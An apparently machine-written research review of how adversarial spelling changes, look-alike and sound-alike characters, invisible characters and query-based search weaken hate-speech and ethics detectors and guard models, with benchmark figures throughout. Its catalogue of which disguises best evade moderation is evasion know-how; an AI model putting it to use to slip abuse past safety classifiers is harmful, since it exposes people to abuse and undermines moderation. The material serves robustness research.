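# Adversarial text perturbations and how they affect language models' detection of ethical issues

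## Ethical-issue detection and the kinds of text perturbation

An adversarial text perturbation is a deliberate change to a piece of writing that keeps its meaning for a human reader but changes how a machine classifies it. The change can be as small as one wrong letter or as large as a complete rewording. Social media platforms and AI chatbot companies use software to find hate, abuse, threats and leaked personal data in more text than human staff could read, and perturbations can cause that software to miss them. For example, an insult typed with a digit in place of a letter is still an insult, but the software may no longer flag it. Here, *detector* means any system that decides whether a text contains an ethical problem.

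### What a detector has to find

In *Research of Multidimensional Adversarial Examples in LLMs for Recognizing Ethics and Security Issues* (2024), Liu, Li, Cao and colleagues slightly altered texts from several datasets and scored how well ERNIE Bot V2.2.3, a large language model chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, recognised the problems in them. The ethics categories were discrimination and prejudice, values, and ethical conflicts; the security categories were false information, privacy violations and network security. They concluded that ERNIE Bot did well, though not perfectly. Baidu replaced that version long ago, so the result is little guide to current models. The categories are still a useful reminder that the subject is much wider than hate speech, the focus of most later measurement.

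Hate speech has no single definition. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of hate-speech detectors, uses the United Nations' definition, which covers attacks and demeaning language aimed at people because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, gender or any "other identity factor". OpenAI's guide for developers has a closed list of identities instead, and classes hateful content about any other group, such as chess players, as harassment. Research datasets differ too. Of the four described in *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026), one excludes attacks on people solely for being male, white or heterosexual. Another includes age and pregnancy among the protected characteristics and exempts reclaimed slurs, which a third does not mention. When Paschalides and colleagues gave models each dataset's own definition, up to 28% of a model's decisions changed.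 Agreement with the human annotators rose significantly in 29% of the comparisons and fell in just as many. A label is therefore correct only under a particular definition, and giving a model that definition does not guarantee that the model applies it.

Outside hate speech, the boundaries between categories are even less clear. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, has one broad category of unethical acts that includes discrimination, stereotypes, insults, threats and defamation, and a separate one for the unauthorised disclosure of personal information such as names, addresses and medical records. Privacy is an unusual case for perturbation because an address with enough wrong letters is no longer anyone's address, so the change may remove the harm along with the evidence. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, observe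 that the field has no common standard for harm categories and that each dataset and model uses its own.

Ethical issues also include wrongful conduct in a story, which may contain no offensive wording. To study how models judge such conduct, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum whose users describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model had to choose one of five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or the post does not give enough information to decide. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva hold that correctness is undefined for such cases, and they measure only whether the verdict stays the same when the story is told differently.

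The difference between ethical-issue detection and hate detection is real but easy to overstate. In *SinoGlyphBench*, a test of Chinese content moderation (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two annotators independently sorted 980 texts into hostile, abusive, benign and context-dependent. Before they reconciled their differences, their agreement was 0.333 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. HateBench's labellers reached 0.846 on a comparable scale, but they were judging machine-written answers to six simple prompts, which were probably easier cases.

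### How detectors reach a decision

To build a *trained classifier*, people label thousands of texts, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match their labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that this process never uses the written policy itself. The classifier has to infer the policy from whatever the texts labelled unsafe have in common. It usually outputs a score between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses the score above which a text is flagged. Such classifiers are fast and cheap to run, and they can be very accurate on material like their training data, but they can fail badly on other material. Paschalides and colleagues found that macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and averages over the labels, fell by up to 54 points when they moved classifiers from one hate-speech dataset to another.

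Shen and colleagues replaced the words of a text one at a time with a placeholder and recorded how much the detector's output changed. The most influential words were mostly names of identity groups, along with derogatory words such as "inferior" and "weak". If a decision depends on two or three words, changing them may be enough to reverse it.

A *moderation service* is a detector that a company runs on its own computers and lets others query. OpenAI's service returns an overall flag, a yes or no for each category, and a score for each category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes how the company wrote sentence templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap sometimes with a demographic group and sometimes with a random object, so that the same adjective appeared in hateful and harmless sentences. Adding 69,000 such examples to the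 training data of an earlier version raised its average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 would mean that every hateful text ranked above every harmless one. OpenAI also warns that it upgrades the underlying model and that rules built on its scores may need recalibration. Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that appears in many perturbation studies, closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, after which nobody will be able to retest the many published results on it.

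A *guard model* is a language model trained to label what goes into or comes out of another model. Qwen3Guard comes in two variants. Developers give the generative one instructions, a policy and a conversation, and it generates a verdict of safe, controversial or unsafe, together with a category. The controversial label is for content on which reasonable policies differ, and the operator decides whether to treat it as safe or unsafe. With controversial cases counted as unsafe, the largest version scored 91.4 on the Aegis benchmark and 68.8 on OpenAI's moderation test set. With those cases counted as safe, the same model scored 76.0 and 81.3.

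Some newer guard models take the policy as an input. NVIDIA's Nemotron moderator applies whatever policy the operator supplies and can return either a label alone or brief reasoning followed by a label. The reasoning helps an auditor, but Singh and colleagues found that it did not consistently improve accuracy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard always reasons from a supplied policy. OpenAI concedes that the model is too slow to run on everything on a large platform, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it.

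The last kind of detector is a general-purpose language model given a prompt followed by the text. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) distinguishes zero-shot prompting, which only describes the abuse, from few-shot prompting, which adds some worked examples. Such models are strong detectors, and in the comparison by Paschalides and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol reached a macro-F1 of 0.976 on HateCheck, a set of constructed test cases. But the commercial language models significantly outperformed, on only one of the four datasets, all the much cheaper models built to choose between fixed answers.

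Prompted models normally return a label without a score. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) could rank texts by the scores of trained classifiers but had only discrete answers from GPT-5.1. Labels alone don't show every effect of a perturbation. With a threshold of 0.5, one misspelling may lower a score from 0.95 to 0.60 without changing the decision, while another may lower it to 0.45 and let the text through. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a replication of HateBench, uses a separate threshold for each detector, and any success rate depends partly on where those thresholds are set.

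### When a change counts as a perturbation

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, give the usual formal definition. Let *x* be the original text, *y* its correct label, *F* the detector and *x′* the altered text. The alteration succeeds when three things hold:

> *F*(*x*) = *y*,  *F*(*x′*) ≠ *y*,  and  *x* ~ *x′*

In words, the detector classifies the original text correctly and the altered text incorrectly, and the two texts are equivalent. The first condition excludes texts that the detector already missed, since nobody needs to disguise those. Nearly all the difficulty is in defining equivalence, written ~. For images, it means that a person cannot see the difference, but for text it has to mean that the two versions say the same thing, so that *y* is still the correct label for *x′*. If *y* no longer applies, a changed output is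 not an error. In an example from Chai and colleagues, someone who replaces a hateful post with "It's okay" gets past the detector, but the new post is no longer hateful.

The definition comes from computer vision, where it is much easier to satisfy. In the standard example, an image classifier correctly identified a photograph of a panda with a probability of 57.7%. After a slight adjustment to the pixels, the picture looked the same to people, but the classifier labelled it a gibbon with a probability of 99.3%. This is possible because a digital image is a grid of numbers, so one can change every number slightly and keep the total change below some bound. Shen and colleagues write their definition for text in this form, with *x\** = *x* + Δ*x* and ‖Δ*x*‖ < ε, where Δ*x* is the change, the double bars measure its size and ε is the largest change a person would fail to notice.

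The formula does not literally apply to text, because a letter or word cannot be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (2023) points out that even small changes to text are usually visible, and that swapping one word can change a sentence's meaning. Researchers have added noise to embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model turns words into before processing them. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes that this alters the embeddings and leaves the sentence unchanged. Someone posting a comment can submit only text, so they cannot make this kind of change.

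A deeper problem is that the size of an edit does not show how much it changes the meaning. "Chess players are not stupid people" differs from "Chess players are stupid people" by one short word and means the opposite, while a thorough paraphrase may share no words with the original and mean the same. In one of the datasets that Paschalides and colleagues used, annotators made minimal edits, such as inserting a negation, to flip the correct label. Because they change the label, these edits are not perturbations under the definition. Text researchers therefore use substitutes for ε. Shen and colleagues report the share of words changed, a computed similarity of meaning and a measure of fluency. None of these establishes that the original label is still correct for the altered text, which must be tested separately.

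### Characters, words and sentences

Text has layers, and a perturbation can work on any of them. Here is one mildly abusive sentence with a change at each level.

| Level | Sentence | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Chess players are stupid people. | |
| Character | Chess players are stup1d people. | A digit replaces a letter |
| Word | Chess players are dim people. | A synonym replaces a word |
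| Sentence | Nobody at a chess club has much going on upstairs. | The whole sentence is new |

*Character-level changes* affect letters, symbols, spacing or the written characters themselves. A reader can easily skip over them, but the detector may receive quite different tokens (the word pieces into which a language model splits its input). Other scripts allow different changes. For example, Wang and colleagues split Chinese characters into their visible components, so that 加 ("add") becomes 力口, or replace a component with a similar-looking symbol from another script.

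*Word-level changes* replace, insert or remove whole words. The resulting text is still spelled correctly, so a spelling corrector can't undo them. *Sentence-level changes* rewrite a sentence or a passage, sometimes by changing the narrator. For example, van Nuenen and Sachdeva turn a first-person account of a quarrel into a third-person one.

The levels are a convenient grouping, and some methods belong to more than one. TextBugger, one of the methods in HateBench, uses both synonyms and typing errors. Whether the altered text is equivalent to the original becomes more debatable further down the table. Anyone can see that "stup1d" is "stupid", but whether the remark about what goes on upstairs is as abusive as the original is a matter of judgement, and a moderator might remove one and not the other.

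### Fixed and optimised perturbations

The same misspelling can be produced in two ways. A *fixed perturbation* follows a rule set in advance, without using the detector's output. For SinoGlyphBench, Wang and colleagues compiled a catalogue of character substitutions by hand, kept only those where the source character remained recognisable, and applied them without regard to how any of their 12 models would respond.

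A program searches for an *optimised perturbation* by querying the detector, using the outputs to choose its next change, and stopping when the decision flips. Four of the five methods in HateBench identify the words that most affect the detector's output and mainly change those; the fifth has a language model paraphrase the text. The average number of queries per text ranged from 11 for paraphrasing to 504 for one of the synonym methods.

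Fixed perturbations show how a detector handles a particular way of writing, while optimised ones show something closer to its worst case, so their results look worse. The most successful method in HateBench got about 97% of flagged texts past each of three detectors, whereas the models in SinoGlyphBench lost 24.3% of their correct decisions. Searching may not explain the whole gap, since the languages, detectors and alterations also differ, but part of the gap comes from the number of attempts. If each altered version has a 5% chance of getting past the detector and the attempts are independent, one attempt per text gives a success rate of 5%, and a hundred attempts give more than 99%. A success rate from a search is therefore hard to interpret without the number of queries used.

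### Measuring the effect

Suppose a detector flags 80 of 100 harmful texts. After someone perturbs all 100, the detector flags 60 of those 80 and none of the 20 it missed before.

The *false-negative rate* is the share of harmful texts that the detector fails to flag, which rises here from 20% to 40%. The *attack success rate* is the share of originally flagged texts that the detector misses after the change, here 20 out of 80, or 25%. *Conditioned accuracy* is the share of originally correct decisions that are still correct after the change, here 60 out of 80, or 75%.

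In this example the last two figures add up to 100%, because every text is harmful and the detector can only flag it or not. They may not add up to 100% elsewhere. SinoGlyphBench, for example, has four labels, so a model that changes its label for a text from "hostile" to "abusive" loses a correct decision although it still treats the text as harmful. The success rate also depends on which texts are counted. If a researcher counted all 100 altered texts, including the 20 that never needed altering, it would be 40%.

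The false-negative rate after perturbation also depends on the assumption that the detector flags nothing new. If 5 of the 20 missed texts are now flagged, perhaps because the odd spelling looks suspicious, that rate drops to 35%, while the attack success rate stays at 25%. This happens in practice on a large scale. The models in SinoGlyphBench lost 24.3% of their correct decisions, yet overall accuracy fell by only 5 points. If about 65% of the original decisions were correct, as they were on a smaller and more tightly balanced part of the benchmark, the loss amounts to some 16 points. About 11 points must then have come back from wrong decisions that turned right, so the small fall in accuracy hides how many decisions changed.

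All of these figures except conditioned accuracy leave out harmless texts. A detector that flags everything has a false-negative rate of zero, so researchers also need to measure the *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless texts that the detector flags. Wang and colleagues found that perturbation raised the false-positive rate by 4.7 points and the false-negative rate by 6.1 points.

Moral verdicts on stories have no correct answer, so researchers measure the *flip rate*, the share of verdicts that change after a perturbation. This rate needs a baseline because a language model can give different verdicts on the same text. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore ran each unaltered story three times and used the most frequent verdict as the reference. Small edits, such as removing one sentence or changing an irrelevant detail, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. The models' verdicts on unaltered stories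 varied between runs in 4% to 13% of cases, so the edits may not have caused most of the 7.5%.

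## How a model processes altered spelling

A language model can often recognise "idiot" in "idi0t", as people do, but in more steps. Software converts the stored characters into tokens, the model's early layers combine the tokens into something like a word, and later layers use that word to assess the text. Altered spelling can cause a mistake at any of these steps.

### From characters to tokens

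A computer stores every character as a number. In Unicode, the standard catalogue of characters, the Latin letter "o" is number 111 and the Cyrillic letter that looks just like it is number 1086. If someone swaps one for the other in a word, the word looks the same, but a program receives a different sequence of numbers. Unicode also has invisible characters.

A tokenizer then cuts the sequence into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* names byte pair encoding as the most popular method and lists Llama, Gemma and Qwen2 among the models that use it. To build the vocabulary, a program starts from single characters, finds the two neighbours that occur together most often in a large body of text, joins them into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. If the text contains "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times and "pun" 12 times, then "p" and "u" are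 neighbours 17 times, more than any other pair, so "pu" becomes a token. In the next round, the most common pair is "pu" and "n", which occurs 12 times, so "pun" becomes a token too. Common words therefore end up as single tokens, while rare strings, including most misspellings, stay split into several tokens.

BERT, a small language model released by Google in 2018 and the basis for many trained classifiers, uses a related method called WordPiece. Its tokenizer takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of a word, then does the same with the remainder. *Neural Word Decomposition Models for Abusive Language Detection* (2019) gives the example of "idiotic", which the tokenizer splits into "idiot" and "ic". The same rule splits "idiott" into "idiot" and "t", which keeps the insult intact as a token. An error inside the word does more damage. In *Noisy Text Data* (2020), the tokenizer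 split "natuee", a misspelling of "nature", into "nat", "ue" and "e", none of which has much to do with nature.

Spaces and punctuation break words up further. BERT's tokenizer splits text at both before matching it to its vocabulary, so no token can span the space in "id iot". "I.d.i.o.t.s", an evasive spelling from *ToxCCIn* (2021), becomes eleven tokens, one for each letter and full stop. Replacing a letter with a Cyrillic look-alike also prevents a match with "idiot", because tokenizers have separate entries for Cyrillic text (Llama 4's has 1,439, according to *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (2026)). If the vocabulary lacks a character, WordPiece marks the whole word as unknown, whereas byte pair encoding marks only that character, according to Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization*.

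Tokenizers can also split correctly spelled words. *Lone Pine at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) points out that BERT's tokenizer splits "moron" into "mo" and "ron". With enough comments containing "moron" in its training data, a classifier can learn that those two pieces together make an insult. A new misspelling is harder to recognize because its combination of pieces is rare or absent in the training data.

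### From tokens to a word

A language model turns each token into an embedding and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between positions in the text, giving some positions more weight than others. A second component then processes the result at each position. The list of numbers at a position after a given layer is that position's *hidden state*.

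Studies of models' internals have found signs that models reassemble split words. In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), the last token of a split word drew more than usual on the tokens just before it in the first two layers, and less than usual afterwards. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) traced the process in twelve models and found that attention passes on a signal from the earlier pieces, which the feed-forward network combines with the last piece. The 2026 study's method compares each split word with a single-token version, so it cannot show whether models also reassemble names, technical terms and other rare words that the tokenizer always splits.

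Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested whether models actually need the reassembled word. They gave three models quiz questions with one token per character and the spelling unchanged. After each layer they compared every hidden state with the embeddings of the whole vocabulary and kept the five best matches. Their recovery score is

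> *R* = |*T* ∩ *P*| / |*T*|

where *T* is the set of tokens in the normally split question and *P* is the set of all the matches. At its best layer, Gemma-2-9B recovered about 96% of the tokens, and it lost only 3.5 to 7.8 points of accuracy. A high score does not guarantee good answers, though. On the easiest questions Llama-3.2-3B recovered 70% of the tokens and lost 36 points, while Qwen2.5-7B recovered 54% and lost 2. Timing may explain some of this, since Llama recovered only about a quarter of its tokens in the early layers.

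Yang and colleagues then erased the recovered words by subtracting the part of the hidden states that matched each word. Accuracy dropped sharply when they did this from an early layer onwards, but hardly at all when they started at a late one. Blocking attention among the letters of each word in the early layers also reduced both recovery and accuracy. These results are stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the model's internals. But all the letters were correct and in order, so a model that can reassemble "i-d-i-o-t" may still fail on "idoit". *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) points out that a typo changes the visible text and not just its division into tokens.

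### Text with a stray character after every letter

In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted one, two or three invisible characters after every visible one, drawn at random from a set of 256. This breaks up the usual tokens and adds characters that do not belong in the text. With one insertion per visible character, "the" becomes six tokens, three of them noise. They wanted to discourage students from pasting exam questions into chatbots. They tested models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and some of these models on 100 programming problems from the Chinese contest site Luogu.

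The table shows the percentage of maths problems that models solved for each number of invisible characters inserted after every visible one. In thinking mode, a model reasons at length before it answers, as DeepSeek-Reasoner always does.

| Model | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 82.2 | 61.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 36.6 |
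| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 66.3 | 34.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 43.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 |

On the programming problems, three insertions lowered DeepSeek-Reasoner's score from 60.8 to 40.8 and Qwen3-30B's score in thinking mode from 53.2 to 0.8. The Llama models did worst. Llama3.1-70B solved 93.6% of the unaltered maths problems but 10.0% of those with one insertion.

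In larger models, token splitting caused little of the accuracy loss from inserted characters. When Zhuo and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B clean maths problems with one token per character, it solved 91.4%, compared with 43.4% when they added a stray character after each letter. Llama3.1-70B solved 88.3% of the clean problems split the same way. Splitting alone greatly reduced accuracy only in small models such as Qwen3-0.6B, which fell from 58.9% to 24.0%.

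Qwen3-30B's accuracy depended heavily on the kind of noise. Randomly inserting zero, one or two characters lowered accuracy more than inserting exactly one every time (25.8% against 43.4% accuracy, without thinking), although the average number of insertions is the same. Varied characters did more harm than one repeated character, and visible characters generally did more than invisible ones. Adding a long, irrelevant introduction to each problem lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point on clean text, but from 43.4% to 5.2% on text with one character inserted every time. The model did better in Chinese, perhaps because each Chinese character carries more information.

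Inserting one "A" after every character reduced accuracy to 3.2%, which was unexpectedly lower than the accuracy with two. The tokenizer had been joining the inserted letters to their neighbours, and the anomaly disappeared when Zhuo and colleagues forced it to give each character its own token. Misleading tokens can therefore reduce accuracy more than single-letter tokens do.

Some models repaired the text as part of their answer. With one insertion and thinking mode off, Qwen3-30B wrote out a cleaned-up version of the problem in 67.3% of its responses. It solved 93% of the problems it rewrote correctly. When its rewrite contained mistakes, it solved 28%, no better than the 33% it solved without rewriting. Telling it to remove the noise raised its overall accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and a worked example raised it to 78.8%. Llama3.1-70B rewrote the problem in only 5% of responses, but a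 worked example raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 50.8%.

Those results all come from the models' outputs. Zhuo and colleagues also looked inside the models, with less decisive results. In most layers of Qwen3-30B, the hidden states for clean and noisy text had a similarity above 0.6, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. In Qwen3-14B, some attention units gave most of their weight to the real characters. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that the model learns to ignore noise gradually, layer by layer, rather than applying a rule such as "skip every second character". The outputs fit this idea because the model wrote "the" as one token rather than letter by letter. In the one problem they followed closely, the similarity also fell as the noisy text went on, whereas a fixed rule should work equally well at any length. They did not disable the attention units, so the study does not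 show whether the model depends on them.

### From the word to a judgment

A trained classifier computes its score from the last layer's hidden states, while a generative guard model or a prompted model predicts its verdict as the next token. In both cases, the verdict can be wrong because the later layers never received a usable representation of the altered word.

Small classifiers are especially vulnerable to altered spelling because their output can depend on a few words. In *Adv-BERT* (2020), a single typo in the most informative word of a sentence reduced BERT's accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative from 92.9% to 69.0%. A typo in the least informative word reduced it only to 91.7%. In *SWE2* (2024), an older hate-speech classifier treated a misspelled insult as an unknown word and failed to flag the message.

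A large language model can also use the surrounding words to interpret a misspelled one. It is trained mostly to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, including text with typing errors, and in "Only a complete idoit would park there" the other words leave few candidates for the misspelled one. Size also appears to help. On the easiest questions that Yang and colleagues used, splitting the text into one token per character lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 24.5 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by only 2.3. But Mistral-7B's score fell by 58.4 points, so size alone is not enough.

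Altered spelling may defeat detectors because it breaks tokens, but the best evidence for this comes from a study of maths problems, *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Swapping adjacent letters in 10% of the words reduced Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 84.5% to 56.9%, while adding fillers such as "um" left it at 84.0%. In 4,160 cases from four models, the amount of token breakage was the best single predictor of whether a correct answer would turn wrong.

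The same study also contains good evidence that broken tokens alone don't explain the harm. For Llama-3.3-70B, misreadings typical of scanning software broke more tokens than swapped letters did, but they lowered accuracy in maths from 95% to only 91%, while swapped letters lowered it to 79%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the fragments, which were familiar after scanning errors and strange after swaps. Breaking tokens that a problem depended on lowered accuracy by 21 points, compared with 2.5 points for tokens in an irrelevant sentence. They conclude that broken tokens are necessary for the harm but not sufficient. Even "necessary" looks too strong, because altered numbers were the best predictor of failure in maths, and a number with two digits swapped is still an ordinary number. Similarly, typing "maroon" for "moron" removes the insult but leaves a normal word.

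An altered spelling seems to hide an ethical problem when it turns the words that express the problem into something the model has not learned to connect with them. Two results from abuse detection suggest that this unfamiliarity matters more than whether the word is broken into pieces. In *Neural Word Decomposition Models*, a classifier that worked on whole words missed an attack containing "idiotic", but one that received "idiot" and "ic" caught it, so splitting a word can help. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) describes a detector that processes characters and so has no word pieces to break. It still did worse as the share of disguised spellings rose, and it recovered fully after training on such spellings.

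Zhu and colleagues also intervened inside four open models. Restoring normal attention while leaving the broken tokens in place made three of them significantly worse, and restoring both attention and tokens recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three. They had access only to the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Mistyped keys reduced its average accuracy over four tasks from 90.8% to 81.5%, and from 90.5% to 75.8% when it reasoned at length. In the tests by Zhuo and colleagues, by contrast, longer reasoning had generally helped. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning carries early errors forward, but outputs alone cannot establish that. All of these internal measurements come from quizzes and maths, so they show how a model recovers a word but give no direct evidence of how it decides whether the word is abusive in context.

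A model can still misjudge a text after recovering the original spelling perfectly. Once it has recovered "idiot", it must distinguish an insult from a quoted insult or a writer's complaint about their own mistake. For this reason, Wang and colleagues measured reading, recovery and judgment separately in Chinese moderation.

A detector can also flag a text without understanding it, as with coded language. *ToxCCIn* describes a classifier that wrongly flagged a comment and picked out "brown" as its most toxic word, probably because it relied on patterns of expression. Odd spelling could be another such pattern if it often accompanies abuse in the training data. A detector that flags "idi0t" may have recognized the insult or only reacted to the zero, and the label alone is not enough to tell which. A typo can also create a rude fragment in innocent text. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026),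 "asssembly" is split into "ass" and "sembly".

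## Character-level changes and missed harmful content

Altering the characters of an insult disguises it only if people can still read the result. Detectors don't always do best on the changes that people read most easily. In Chinese, for example, people find sound-alike characters easier to read than characters split into parts, but language models miss far more of the abuse written in sound-alikes. Much of the early research was on English, where recent models detect abuse despite most simple disguises.

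### Misspellings, spaces and look-alike letters

People who misspell an insult on purpose repeat letters, drop them, or replace them with digits or symbols. Ye, Le and Lee (2023), in *NoisyHate*, took such spellings from social media and made 2,120 altered comments, each with one of these spellings in place of a word that strongly affected a toxicity classifier's score. Paid workers then compared the altered comments with the originals. They located the change in 1,707 comments and judged 1,339 of those alterations (78.4%) to be good. They rejected more than 30% of the alterations with missing letters, such as "stupd", or with symbols in place of letters, such as "5tupid", both of which leave the reader to supply part of the word.

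Extra spaces and full stops, as in "stu.pid", leave every letter in place. Look-alike letters and invisible characters change a text's appearance even less, and a reader may not notice them, but they greatly increase the number of tokens a model has to process. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026), which is about software for spotting AI-written text, describes a scoring limit of 512 tokens. This limit truncated 87.3% of the texts with look-alike letters and 99.4% of those with invisible spaces, compared with 5.2% of unaltered texts. A moderation classifier with a similar limit would not process the end of a long comment.

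Large models may cope better with invisible characters than with odd spellings. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) tested five models on harmful requests written in various forms. The models usually understood requests with invisible characters or added emoji, but failed to understand far more often when digits and symbols replaced letters. The experiment measured answers to requests, not moderation decisions. The amount of noise also matters, since Zhuo and colleagues greatly reduced accuracy in maths by putting an invisible character after every visible one.

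A single misspelling used to be enough to get a toxic English comment past a detector. Researchers reported that changing "idiot" to "idiiot" lowered one comment's toxicity score on Perspective from 0.84 to 0.20, and that changing "moron" to "mo.ron" lowered another's from 0.80 to 0.13. When Ye and colleagues checked again in 2022, the altered comments scored 0.88 and 0.86. Those examples were already public, so the improvement may not extend to every new spelling.

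Current language models do much better. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) asked models for the standard form of unconventional spellings, and most got every one right. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four recent models on HateCheck, whose 3,728 English cases include altered spellings. Balanced accuracy, which gives hateful and harmless texts equal weight, was between 0.953 and 0.966. One model, Hy4 Preview, still missed 32 hateful statements about women, nine of which had unusual spelling. But it caught the same statements when they were about any other group, so spelling was at most part of the cause. HateCheck's spellings are also fixed, and a program that searches for the most damaging typo, as some methods in HateBench do, is a harder test.

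Small classifiers are still vulnerable to character-level changes. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) altered 520 harmful requests in Polish and counted how many of their classifier's decisions changed. The classifier made five decisions about each text. Repeated letters changed 14.6% of decisions, inserted spaces 10.0%, digits in place of letters 7.1%, look-alike letters 5.5% and missing accents 2.6%. The classifier's training had already included the last three kinds of change, which may largely explain why they had the smallest effects. On a Polish version of HateCheck, the classifier caught 41% of the hateful texts with added spaces, compared with 54% of hateful texts overall.

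### Sound-alike characters and emoji in Chinese

Many Chinese characters share a pronunciation, so a writer can swap one for another that sounds the same. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the mild insult 歪瓜裂枣 becomes 外挂列早. The new characters make no sense together, but a native speaker can pronounce them and guess the original phrase. A model receives ordinary characters whose usual meanings are unrelated to the insult, whereas a misspelling like "idi0t" is at least an unusual string.

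In *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on an earlier generation of models. They took 4,582 sentences, half of them offensive, and replaced about 30% of the characters with sound-alikes or emoji. Where no emoji matched a word, their program used the emoji for another word with the same sound. With instructions in Chinese, GPT-4o's macro-F1 was 0.796 on the original sentences, 0.727 on the sound-alikes and 0.754 on the emoji versions. Detection with a simple list of offensive words fell from 0.300 to 0.003 on the sound-alikes.

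Xiao and colleagues also tried adding pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese sounds in Latin letters, since a sound-alike has nearly the same pinyin as the original. This raised GPT-4o's score on the sound-alikes to 0.741 but lowered its score on the original sentences to 0.763. The three other language models did worse on the sound-alikes. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

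Yang and colleagues compared a wider range of changes. They altered toxic sentences in eight ways, changing about 28% of the characters each time, and asked four Chinese speakers to rate the results from 1 (completely unreadable) to 5 (fully readable). They discarded sentences that scored below 3. The table gives the average rating for each change and the share of toxic texts flagged, averaged over nine language models given instructions in Chinese.

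| Change | Readability | Texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 86% |
| Traditional characters in place of simplified ones | 4.5 | 90% |
| Full pinyin in place of characters | 4.4 | 79% |
| Sound-alike characters | 4.2 | 51% |
| Emoji | 3.9 | 74% |
| Characters in a different order | 3.8 | 77% |
| Similar-looking characters | 3.7 | 69% |
| Characters split into components | 3.5 | 69% |
| First letters of the pinyin only | 3.5 | 57% |

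Sound-alikes are the clearest case of a change that people can read but models often cannot. By contrast, the models flagged slightly more texts in traditional characters than in the original versions, even though computers encode traditional characters differently. This is probably because the models have trained on plenty of text from Taiwan and Hong Kong, where traditional characters are standard.

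Pinyin initials are a more doubtful case because some of the missed texts may have been unclear to people too. The letters "sr", for example, can stand for the Chinese for "birthday" or "kill someone", and only the context shows which is meant. The four raters had also checked which words in the original sentences were toxic, so they may have known what to look for.

The language of the instructions mattered much more for sound-alikes than for unaltered texts. GPT-4o flagged 81% of the unaltered texts with Chinese instructions and 77% with English ones, compared with 49% and 21% of the sound-alikes. An English prompt that seems adequate for ordinary Chinese can therefore be a poor choice for disguised Chinese.

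After training on only ten examples of these changes, GPT-4o-mini flagged at least 95% of the texts in each of three classes of change, but it also flagged 31% of harmless texts, up from 3%. *Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) describes a method that restores the original words instead.

### Altered shapes in SinoGlyphBench

For SinoGlyphBench, Wang and colleagues split Chinese characters into components or replaced components with similar-looking foreign symbols, such as Japanese ones. The 980 texts came from three earlier datasets, including the one by Yang and colleagues. In each text, annotators marked the few words that decide the label, such as an insult or the group it targets. The researchers then altered only these words, only the background, or both. In a balanced subset of 157 texts, the decisive words and the background have the same number of characters that can be changed, so a difference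 in results cannot come from one having more characters to alter.

The 12 models included GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Ten of the 12 also received the texts as images. The researchers compared each answer with the same model's answer to the unaltered text under the same conditions, for a total of 176,916 paired evaluations. Overall, false negatives on harmful texts rose by 6.1 points, false positives rose by 4.7 points, and conditioned accuracy was 75.7%. The effect depended on where the changes were.

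| Part of the text altered | Conditioned accuracy | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 81.6% | 2.1 points |
| Decisive words only | 77.3% | 4.4 points |
| Both | 68.3% | 8.5 points |

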